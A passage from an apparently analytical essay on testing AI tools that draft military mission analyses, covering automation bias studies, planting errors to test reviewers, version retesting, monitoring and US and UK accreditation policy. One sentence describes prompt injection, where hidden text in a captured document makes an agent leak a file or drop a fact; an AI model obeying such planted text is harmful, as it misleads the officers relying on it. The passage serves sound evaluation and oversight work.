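The clock should start when the staff receives the order and stop when a named officer approves the brief. In this invented example, a staff of four does mission analysis for the two bridges:

| Work | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and drafting | 5 hours | 2 hours |
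| Checking against the packet | 30 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Correcting and checking again | 30 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Total | 6 hours | 5 hours |

The tool saves three hours of drafting. The officers then spend an extra hour and a quarter on checking, because they have to look up where the facts came from, most of which they would already know if they had written the brief themselves. They find the missing load limit, an invented phase line and a march time that is 40 minutes short. Fixing these takes 45 minutes longer than an ordinary correction, partly because a new march time changes the rest of the timetable, so the net saving is one hour.

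The staff finished only 17% sooner in this trial, although a vendor could truthfully advertise a 60% cut in drafting time. Saving an hour is still useful three days before an attack, but the tool would not meet the brigade's original claim, which allowed four hours, including checking.

Adding up separate logs for drafting and checking can also miss the time a bad draft wastes before anyone finds the fault. In a wargame at the Army War College in July 2025, the organisers at first discouraged a team from using Donovan, a Scale AI product running GPT-4o. They allowed it early in the game, and the team immediately asked it for solutions. The players realised only thirty minutes into the game that Donovan's plan ignored limits on resources. Even then, one player objected, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly made the team lose the game, though they call their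 evidence anecdotal. Timing the work from the order's arrival to the final approval includes such delays.

Timing a staff only until its order is approved leaves out later corrections, which fall on other people. Suppose the staff overlooks a load limit and sends its order to three battalions, where four officers each spend an extra hour replanning, or 12 officer-hours in total. If the tool saves four officer-hours per order, one for each member of the staff, then one extra error of this kind in every three orders cancels the whole saving. The organisers should therefore keep a trial open for a day or two after approval, hand the orders to officers playing the battalions and record how long they spend on questions and changes.

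Officers can also save time by checking less. If the staff in the example skipped the extra checking and the resulting corrections, it would finish in three hours, and the tool would seem to have halved the work. The brief would still route 60-tonne tanks over a bridge with a 40-tonne limit, so the time saved means little unless the trial also reports the critical errors left in each approved brief.

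## Testing whether officers catch the tool's errors

Officers normally read an AI-drafted order before it goes out, so the number of errors that reach the battalions depends on the officers as well as the tool. Testers can measure how well officers catch errors by planting some in drafts and counting how many the officers find. Earlier research on how people treat a machine's advice helps testers decide which errors to plant.

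### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves a draft that gives the eastern bridge's weight limit as 80 tonnes instead of 40. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the draft leaves out the limit and the reviewer never asks whether the bridge has one.

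In 2003, Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures. The system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification went wrong, and established practice favoured the automated settings. A missile crew has far less time than a planning staff, so the case is poor evidence of how often officers would miss a wrong load limit. The practice of defaulting to the machine is more relevant, because a headquarters that sends out the tool's drafts unless somebody objects has adopted much the same default.

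Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault: rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A planner has more time to think, but makes the same mistake by deleting a correct warning about the bridge because "the machine always exaggerates".

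Time pressure could worsen all three faults. A hurried reviewer is less likely to open the engineers' annex, and so more likely to miss wrong facts and gaps. The reviewer also has less time to find out that a surprising warning is correct.

Fluent prose mainly encourages too much trust. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI software auditors, cites research in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Readers who think they understand a draft have little reason to look for gaps. Fluency might also lead to too little trust later, if a polished draft misleads officers once and they stop believing the good ones.

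Lack of practice probably does the most harm to an officer's ability to notice omissions. An officer who hasn't written a mission analysis for a year may forget which annex usually contains the load limits, and may also fail to recognise that an unfamiliar warning is correct.

### Aircraft, cadets and a doubtful 44%

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on AI advice in a national security task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by a few features. After five practice rounds, they did ten more, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an initial answer in each round. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could follow or ignore it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

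People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This is plausible, but changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The totals of 516 and 1,592 include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and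 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures are doubtful evidence of distrust. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, gives about 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the results. If the count covers every easier round with AI advice, it includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 44.4% figure would then mostly measure how often cadets were right the first time.

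Either way, the result applies to only part of a reviewer's job. Checking one aircraft against a picture guide is a bit like checking one phase line against a map, but a draft plan contains hundreds of such facts, and the evidence for each may be in a different annex. The experiment couldn't test whether participants would notice omissions, because they were always given a question to answer. The cadets were also volunteers with no experience of a real staff.

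### Officers who preferred human advice

Experiments with serving personnel suggest that trusting an AI tool too little is at least as real a problem as trusting it too much. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a realistic replica of an AI targeting system. The team found no automation bias. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, by Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

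This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. It is weaker evidence about whether they catch errors, because it compares willingness to approve strikes, and approving a strike is a mistake only if the recommendation is bad. The seriousness of a request to bomb something is also obvious. An officer might distrust the machine in that case and still miss an error about fuel in the fourth annex of an order. Shereshevsky also urges caution about a single study.

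Surveys of trust are less direct evidence of whether officers catch errors. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to judge hypothetical AI systems. They trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise and left people some control. An officer's stated trust doesn't show how carefully that officer will read an AI-drafted brigade order, even though the order might seem to meet all three conditions because the tool only writes text.

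### A chatbot that gives confident wrong answers

The experiments closest to current staff tools used civilians. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to others.

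People consulted the chatbot a little over half the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Participants without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it wasn't. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

A further experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among regular users of the chatbot, the share of puzzles answered correctly despite a faulty chatbot fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. The limit did not reliably make people more likely to follow wrong advice. Those who consulted the chatbot did so 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Time pressure may therefore let more errors through without making people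 trust the chatbot more.

A staff shouldn't expect its officers to accept 80% of the tool's errors, because Shaw and Nave chose puzzles that mislead people, and a wrong answer didn't affect anyone's life or career. But each puzzle contained everything needed to solve it, whereas the evidence against a wrong march time could be anywhere in a packet of two hundred reports. It seems more likely that officers will show the same rise in confidence than the same exact percentages.

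No published experiment seems to have measured how many gaps officers find in an AI-drafted plan, so a headquarters that wants to know has to run its own test.

### Planting errors in a draft

The tester starts with a draft that experienced officers have checked line by line against the planning packet, then introduces errors. In the brigade's mission analysis, the tester might shorten a march from 90 minutes to 50 and present the villager's rumour about explosives as fact. These changes test whether reviewers accept wrong statements. To test whether reviewers notice omissions, the tester might delete the 40-tonne limit and the ban on artillery fire near the hospital.

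The packet has to contain the evidence officers need to find each planted error. Errors that the tool made in earlier trials are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. After deleting something, the tester should rewrite the paragraph so that it reads smoothly, since the tool's own omissions leave no visible gap. Drafts with planted errors should stay inside the test environment, because an order with a hospital deliberately left out could otherwise be filed with real ones.

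Each draft should contain only a few errors. If reviewers find one on every page, they will read more suspiciously than they would at work. Some drafts should contain none, and reviewers shouldn't know how many errors to expect.

The tester then randomly assigns officers to different conditions. Some get two hours and others thirty minutes. Within each group, half have nothing else to do and half must answer messages from the battalions while they read. Telling some officers that a captain wrote the draft is also useful. If those officers catch 50% of the errors and the ones who think a machine wrote it catch 35%, the difference is automation bias. If both groups catch 35%, the officers are poor proofreaders whoever wrote the draft, and warning them about AI won't help much. The tester should tell the officers about the deception afterwards.

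For the baseline, comparable officers write the same analysis without the tool under otherwise identical conditions, and graders count the errors and omissions in the versions the officers approve.

The catch rate is the number of planted errors found divided by the number planted. It means little without a count of false alarms. Suppose two majors review a draft of 100 items, four of which are wrong. The first challenges three items and is right about two, while the second challenges twelve and is right about three. The second has the higher catch rate, 75% against 50%, but nine of the second major's challenges send someone to check a correct item. With thirty minutes left, the staff may not have time to check all twelve.

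Testers should also record officers' decisions, because an officer can miss an error without being misled by it, or notice one and follow the draft anyway. In an invented trial, 20 officers read a correct draft and 20 read one missing the sentence that gives the load limit. When asked to choose a bridge for the tanks, 2 of the first 20 and 13 of the second 20 choose the eastern bridge, which is the dangerous choice. The omission raises the share choosing it by 55 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 80.

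A college could run such a test with a moderate number of student officers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 20%, the tester needs about 39 independent chances to catch an error in each condition. Some officers are more careful than others, so one officer's results are likely to be correlated. If each officer has four errors to catch and that correlation is 0.2, each condition needs about 63 chances, or 16 officers.

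### How many errors remain

If the tool gets a share e of its items wrong and reviewers catch a share c of those errors, the share still wrong after review is e × (1 − c), assuming reviewers correct everything they catch. The figures below are invented and use a catch rate of 50% for a careful review and 20% for a hurried one.

| Items the tool gets wrong | Still wrong after a careful review | Still wrong after a hurried review |
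|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 12% |

Suppose an unaided staff leaves 10% of its items wrong. The more accurate tool has a lower error rate than that even if nobody reviews its drafts. The less accurate tool's drafts have a lower error rate than the staff's after a careful review, but not after a hurried one. Reviewers would have to catch at least a third of that tool's errors to match the unaided staff.

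The comparison is fair only if the unaided staff worked under the same time pressure. If haste raised the staff's error rate to 14%, the tool's 12% would still be better. A tester who compares hurried reviewers with an unhurried staff could reject a useful tool.

Reviewers can also add errors. If they wrongly "correct" a share f of the items that were right, the error rate rises by (1 − e) × f. With the 4% tool, a careful review and an f of 1%, the final error rate is about 3% instead of 2%. If f is 3%, it is 4.9%, which is worse than leaving the draft unreviewed. This is the practical harm of algorithm aversion, and a test that counts only caught errors will miss it.

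Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the tool's errors when the tool improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new version cuts the tool's error rate from 15% to 4%, but reviewers have come to trust it and now catch only 10% of its errors instead of 50%. The error rate after review falls from 7.5% to 3.6%, so the order still contains about half as many errors as before, even though the tool makes only about a quarter as many. An update is therefore a reason to retest the reviewers as well as the tool.

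Testers should repeat the calculation for critical errors alone. Omissions also need a separate catch rate, which will probably be the lower one.

### Which remedies work?

Source links are the most obvious way to help officers catch errors. Officers will check more march times if they can open the exact paragraph behind each one than if they have to search a forty-page annex. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* cites other studies which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, and reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to a whole document may therefore reassure officers without helping them check the plan.

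Links also don't help an officer notice a fact that is missing from the draft. Listing the annexes and reports that the tool did not use partly solves this, because the officer can then see that it never opened the engineers' annex. Checking each claim against the sources also misses omissions, unless someone also starts from the reports and checks whether their facts appear in the draft.

The evidence for displaying a tool's stated confidence is weaker. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-placed trust. But the researchers randomised the description and the accuracy of the advice separately, so "well-tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others. The label made cadets more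 willing to follow advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. A tool's "high confidence" label could easily have the same effect on a staff. It is worth displaying only if testers have found that items with that label are more often correct.

Having officers make their own estimate before they see the tool's looks more promising. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide first. The low rates in the aircraft experiments are consistent with this. Every participant in those experiments answered before the advice appeared, while Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot first. But the two tasks differ in so many other ways that this comparison alone proves nothing.

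Before reading the tool's draft, the operations officer could spend fifteen minutes with the division's order and write down five things the draft must contain. Writing a full mission analysis first would cancel out the time the tool saves. For the river crossing, the list would surely include how much weight the bridges can carry. This is one of the few remedies aimed at omissions, because it gives the officer something to compare with the draft. A trial should count the fifteen minutes as checking time.

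Two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so adding a second helps less than it would if they caught errors independently. If two officers each independently catch half the errors, together they catch 75%, which reduces the share of wrong items from 4% to 1% for the 4% tool. Suppose instead that half the errors are obvious and each officer catches 90% of them, while the other half are well hidden and each catches 10%. Each still catches 50% overall, but together they catch only 59%, leaving 1.6% of items wrong. Knowing that a colleague has already read the draft may also make the second officer less careful. None of the experiments described above tested pairs of reviewers, so a headquarters should measure the gain before committing officers' time to a second review. A second reviewer from another branch, such as an engineer, may catch errors that the first would never find.

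The evidence that training helps is only suggestive. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, but they also scored much higher during practice (77% against 52%) and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference. In Horowitz and Kahn's curve, a little background in AI went with more reliance on it, which is a reason to be wary of very short courses.

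The evidence for feedback is stronger. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, one group earned a small payment for each correct answer and learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. That group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0% in the control group. It also followed the chatbot's correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and the group still accepted more than half the wrong answers.

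Staffs rarely find out quickly which sentence in an order was wrong. Drafts with deliberately planted errors can provide that feedback, so the same drafts could be used for training as well as testing, provided that the final test uses different errors.

### Freeing officers for judgment

Supporters of AI planning tools reasonably reply that catching errors is only part of an officer's work, and that a tool that extracts tasks from annexes leaves more time to consider whether the bridges are worth the losses. Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces should consider how well people and machines think together, as well as how reliable the model is. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* accepts that AI can lighten mental work, but warns that this also encourages people to hand over their judgment.

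A trial can test whether the tool frees officers to spend more time on judgment. Graders would mark only the parts of the analysis that require it, such as whether the staff anticipated what the commander would have to decide. If officers with the tool score higher on those parts at the same deadline, they are using the time it saves well. If they finish early and score the same, the tool has saved time but hasn't improved their thinking.

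When officers review the tool's work affects whether they catch its errors. An article from the Modern War Institute argues that human intervention at the last moment is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. Planning is slower, but an officer who first sees the tool's work as a finished order, an hour before the deadline, is in a similar position. The staff could instead have the agent stop after mission analysis so that officers can confirm the facts and limits before it develops any options. An engineer who restores the load limit at that point corrects one line instead of a whole timetable.

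Catching errors still depends on a reviewer who knows the subject. US Army doctrine writers now use AI tools, and Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, reports that one tool based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual. The user noticed only because they were an expert on the topic. The error was in a test question, not in doctrine itself, and one anecdote gives no error rate. But such errors are hard to spot, because a question drawn from an old manual can be clear, well written and faithful to its source. The directorate's head, Richard Creed, promises that people will review every line a model produces and adds that they must "know their business". Task & Purpose notes that doctrine writers aren't necessarily experts in each subject they cover. Brigade staff officers may also have to check work outside their expertise, such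 as when an intelligence officer reviews the fuel plan.

Testers can find out how much expertise matters by giving specialists and other officers the same drafts with planted errors. If engineers catch 80% of the errors about bridges and other officers catch 25%, a rule that "an officer" must review the order is too vague.

### Measuring lost skill

Heavy use of the tool could slowly leave fewer such experts. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop judgment by practising it, and that repeatedly deferring to a machine deprives them of that practice. Their argument is theoretical, but there is some evidence from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who often deferred to an AI system's recommendations became worse at diagnosis without it.

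Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots; it’s worse human judgement* (2026) quotes French admiral and NATO commander Pierre Vandier on the need to remain able to criticise what AI produces. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon was keeping its AI users sharp or even monitoring how AI affected them.

A headquarters could monitor the tool's effect on officers' skills fairly easily. Before officers receive the tool, they review a set of drafts seeded with errors and write one mission analysis by hand. They repeat both tasks every six months with new packets of similar difficulty, and a comparable group without the tool does the same. The comparison group is needed because scores can also change as officers change jobs, gain experience and get better at the test.

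Suppose that after a year the tool's users catch 35% of planted errors instead of 50%, while the other group hasn't changed. If the tool gets 4% of items wrong, the share of items still wrong after review rises only from 2% to 2.6%, which a commander might reasonably accept. A rise in the users' own error rate on handwritten analyses, say from 10% to 18%, could be more worrying, because the brigade would have a much weaker staff if the network failed.

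## Approving, retesting and overseeing the tools

A headquarters needs official permission to run an AI tool on a military network. In the US this is usually an authority to operate, which follows a security accreditation. The people who grant it don't test whether the tool writes sound orders, though an officer might take the approval as a sign that it does.

### What accreditation leaves untested

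Accreditors judge how much cybersecurity risk a program would bring to the network. They examine who can log in, where the data go and whether the software has known weaknesses. A capability evaluation tests whether the tool does its task correctly, under what conditions it does so, and how it fails.

Passing accreditation is no reason to expect that a tool will pass a check of its written work, or the reverse. The brigade's planning tool can encrypt every file, record every user, send nothing outside the network and pass accreditation, yet still leave the 40-tonne limit out of every order. Another tool might write excellent orders but would fail accreditation because it copies each planning packet to a company's server abroad. The two checks overlap at prompt injection, since hidden text in a captured document could make an agent leak a file or drop a fact from a summary. Even there, an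 accreditor will look for the leak and may never read the summary.

The same change to a tool can matter a great deal for one check and hardly at all for the other:

| Change | Security accreditation | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor supplies a new model on the same servers | Review of the new component | Full retest |
| The team rewords the tool's instructions | Usually nothing | Retest |
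| The tool gains access to another database | Review of access rights | Retest with packets that need the database |
| The same tool moves to another network | New review | Short test that searches and simulators still work |
| An engineer repairs the login page | Check of the repair | Usually nothing |

Kane and Chaudhry report that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and that nobody in a mid-2026 survey of US defence decision-makers reported less than six months. Vendors update their models every few months, so a version is often out of date by the time accreditors finish reviewing it. Kane and Chaudhry would give such models provisional accreditation by default, as long as a separate capability evaluation still applies. This seems right, because a quicker security review harms the brigade's orders only if officers mistake it for a check on the quality of the orders.

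### Retesting a new version

A staff tool's drafts depend on its model, instructions, document index, simulators and content filter. Changing any of these creates a new version, which needs its own number and a retest.

The tester starts with a regression set, a fixed collection of packets used to find tasks that the old version did correctly and the new one gets wrong. Sixty packets might be enough, with at least one for every serious failure the team has seen, such as missing a load limit that appears only in a scanned table. The tester should run each packet several times.

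Even honest developers fix the failures that a fixed set of test packets exposes, so scores on that set rise faster than the tool improves. The tester therefore also needs fresh packets that no developer has seen. Both the old and new versions of the tool should write drafts from these packets, because otherwise a lower score might only mean that the fresh packets were harder.

In this invented comparison, two versions each write a mission analysis from the same 200 fresh packets, and officers mark every draft for serious errors:

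| | New version has no serious error | New version has a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Old version has no serious error | 174 packets | 6 packets |
| Old version has a serious error | 12 packets | 8 packets |

The old version made serious errors in 20 drafts and the new one in 14, but the improvement could easily be luck. The versions differed on only 18 packets, and the new one did better on 12 of those and worse on six. Two equally good versions would split at least that unevenly about 24% of the time. The six new failures deserve more attention than the totals. If all six involve a missed legal restraint, the new version has a specific fault that the totals don't show, and the brigade should keep the old one until somebody fixes it.

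The team should decide before the retest what would block a release. One sensible rule is to block it if the retest finds any new kind of critical error, whatever the average score. The officers who review the drafts also need to be retested, using drafts with planted errors.

If a model judge does the first pass and an officer then needs half an hour per draft, the 400 drafts take 200 hours, or one working week for five officers. The team can finish within a month of a model's release, but only if it has written the packets beforehand.

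### Monitoring and withdrawal

Some faults will appear only in use, when the enemy or the documents change. Each month, officers who didn't work on the orders could pick 20 of the tool's drafts at random and check them line by line against their packets. Testers could also run the same five packets every night. If the answers to all five change at once, the vendor may have altered something without telling anyone. Counting how often officers correct the tool takes less work than either check, but the count falls both when the tool improves and when officers stop checking its drafts.

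With a withdrawal rule, a headquarters decides in advance what result will take the tool out of use. Suppose that 5% of a tool's drafts normally contain a serious error, and that the headquarters suspends the tool if at least three of the month's 20 sampled drafts contain one. If the true rate jumps to 20%, the rule has about a 79% chance of catching the change in the first month. But a tool still running at 5% has about a 61% chance of being suspended needlessly at least once in a year. Raising the threshold to four drafts cuts that chance to about 17%, but also cuts the chance of catching the jump in the first month to 59%. A staff that can easily return to the previous version should probably accept the false alarms. A single critical error is reason enough to pause use of the tool until somebody has found the cause.

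The staff also needs a fallback, which could be the previous version, if the vendor still supports it, or planning by hand, if the officers still know how. Meanwhile, someone has to find the orders that the faulty version has already drafted, starting with those for the next day. Putting the tool's version number on every order makes this search quick, and without any version numbers it is nearly impossible.

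### Thirty days to field a new model

US policy leaves little time for such checks. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He told its AI office to arrange with vendors to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". Agent Network, one of his seven priority projects, develops agents for battle management and decision support, including campaign planning.

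Hegseth listed authorities to operate and "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, so it could waive the department's own testing manuals but not a test required by law. He acknowledged the tradeoff, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

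Under the strategy, the AI office must measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and their "mission impact", and future funding will depend mainly on usage and impact. Mission impact could include the quality of a plan, but Hegseth doesn't define it, and usage is much easier to measure. He ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days but set no comparable deadline for benchmarks of whether a model's plans are correct.

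The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives testing a larger role. Assurance is one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Systems must be reliable, which the memorandum defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is close to what a capability evaluation measures. Trump also called for an AI test range, if money is available, and gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Officials may keep some of the methods secret, so the lack of a public version wouldn't show that they missed the deadline.

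Kane and Chaudhry mistakenly criticise the memorandum for requiring new models within a month. The text says only "without delay", and the 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy. Their stronger objection is that the memorandum names no office to provide assurance and directs no funding for the work. The defence secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence must write the test methods, but the memorandum doesn't specify who must run the tests on a planning tool before a brigade gets it.

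### What Congress ordered

In the defence authorization act for 2026, Congress took a slower route and ordered three new bodies. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, set out their duties and deadlines:

| Body | Deadline to create it | Next duties |
|---|---|---|
| Team to assess AI models (section 1533) | 1 June 2026 | Standard assessment framework by 1 June 2027, assessments of major systems by 1 January 2028 |
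| Task force on sandboxes (section 1534) | 1 April 2026 | Briefing to Congress by 1 August 2026 |
| Steering committee on advanced AI (section 1535) | 1 April 2026 | Report to Congress by 31 January 2027 |

Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the department had established none of them, and it does not seem to have announced any since. But it may have formed the steering committee without saying so, because, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, it doesn't have to announce this. It does have to brief the defence committees within 30 days of creating the assessment team, so members of Congress may know more than the public.

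Even if all three exist, they won't help a headquarters soon. The assessments of major systems fall due almost two years after the 30-day target was set. Congress also set no pass marks, so the department must decide how well a model has to perform. The sandboxes may be used mainly for training, since Congress put at least as much emphasis on letting people with little technical knowledge try AI safely as on testing.

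For staff work, the most important detail in section 1533 is its definition of a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department. Maven and GenAI.mil easily qualify, but a specialised planning tool that forty officers use at one headquarters would be exempt from the mandatory assessment, even if its drafts affected an entire campaign. Basumallik and colleagues raise the same worry about powerful systems with few users. It would make more sense to base the threshold on the harm that errors in the tool's drafts could cause.

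The assessment team is also not very independent. Congress put the head of the Pentagon's AI office in charge of it, and that office runs GenAI.mil. According to the Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the department moved the office in 2025 under the official responsible for research and engineering, who now also runs the Barrier Removal Board. One chain of command therefore fields the models, waives the rules and leads the assessment. Andrew Mapes, the office's second in command, says the move has helped it work much faster, which may well be right. But an officer who has to show progress on deployment every month has a reason to hope that a retest finds no problems.

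Section 6603 of the same act directs US intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, according to Lawfare, a law and security publication. Once those standards exist, military intelligence sections could use them to test AI-drafted summaries.

### Too few testers

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of new equipment, and has traditionally been the check on the enthusiasm of programme staff. Hegseth cut the office's staff by roughly half in May 2025 and gave it seven days to do it, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The cuts aren't the whole problem, because according to Kane and Chaudhry the office also hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

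The AI office's Responsible AI Division also has too few staff to retest every model that arrives on a 30-day schedule. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten posts. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A working council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy writing guidance on generative AI.

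In November the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The new name changes no law or regulation. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's reorganised website now lists only two officials. Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, and an anonymous source said that the director named in August had left the post. The office says its programmes continue without interruption, which may be true, but an outsider who finds a fault in Maven's summaries no longer knows which official to call.

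### Britain's Taskforce RAID

The British government is also trying to move faster, but has published more about who is involved. In June 2026 it launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID), which reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. Its first areas of work include military planning and intelligence processing. The government's announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, says the taskforce has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls" but will follow the strict policies and assurance processes that apply to all defence AI.

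These two promises could conflict. An exemption from a slow purchasing rule doesn't harm testing, but an exemption from a review that somebody considers merely procedural might. The announcement doesn't list the controls. On a plain reading, JSP 936, the British directive on dependable AI, still applies to the taskforce's planning tools.

The UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* puts the taskforce's budget at £100 million and says the taskforce will measure success in "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated". This is a better aim than counting users, but measuring operational advantage will require a baseline from staffs working without AI.

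Its first partners include Rowden, a British engineering company, and it lists the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and AISI as related organisations. AISI is outside the armed forces, so it could examine planning tools without having a career or a contract at stake, but neither government page says that it will. The government has also promised an advisory group of technical, ethical and operational experts, without saying whether the group can block a tool or publish its advice.

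### The cost of waiting

The case for speed is stronger than critics of the Pentagon sometimes allow. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth calls obstacles to testing and accreditation "operational risks". An old model that misses more load limits than a new one is indeed a risk. Users also find faults that testers didn't imagine. Kane and Chaudhry, who want much more evaluation, agree that the department needed to remove many of its old barriers.

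Suppose a headquarters issues one order a day for 30 days, and 4% of the orders it approves with the old version of its AI drafting tool still contain critical errors. There is an 80% chance that the new version would cut this to 1%, and a 20% chance that a hidden fault would raise it to 8%. A week of testing would find the fault. Without testing, nobody would notice it that month.

| Choice | Expected orders with a critical error |
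|---|---|
| Field the new version at once | 0.72 |
| Test for a week, then field it if it is sound | 0.65 |
| Keep the old version all month | 1.2 |

A short test is narrowly the best choice, and keeping the old version is clearly the worst. If the chance of a hidden fault were below about 15%, fielding at once would be better than testing for a week. These figures are invented, and they cover only 30 days, though an unnoticed fault would continue after that. Still, they suggest that tests should be quick, and a year's delay would be hard to justify for a better tool.

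Learning by fielding works only if somebody notices the errors and traces them to the tool, a condition the calculation leaves out. An officer who catches a wrong bridge limit may correct it and not report it. Without the monthly sample, the headquarters could use a tool for a year and learn that people like it but not how often it is wrong.

The evidence that a model works often comes from the company that sells it. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that vendors provide, which they call "rent-a-bench". A vendor can choose tasks that suit its model, and can run a test several times and publish the best result without lying. But vendors also know their models better than anyone and have good reason to find embarrassing faults before a customer does. Their results are useful as a first filter. A headquarters should then repeat the important parts on private packets, with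 officers who don't work for the vendor.

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, some of which already do classified work. The testers would run adversarial tests, compare models with human analysts, and measure how carefully operators check the output at the speed of real operations. This is a good plan, but it will take years to set up. In the meantime, neighbouring headquarters could test one another's tools, which costs little and at least means that no headquarters grades its own.

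### Who may stop a tool

An officer can always refuse a draft, and a commander can tell the staff to work by hand, but stopping a faulty version everywhere is harder. An accrediting official can withdraw permission on security grounds, but no US text described above names an official who must withdraw a tool when its plans get worse.

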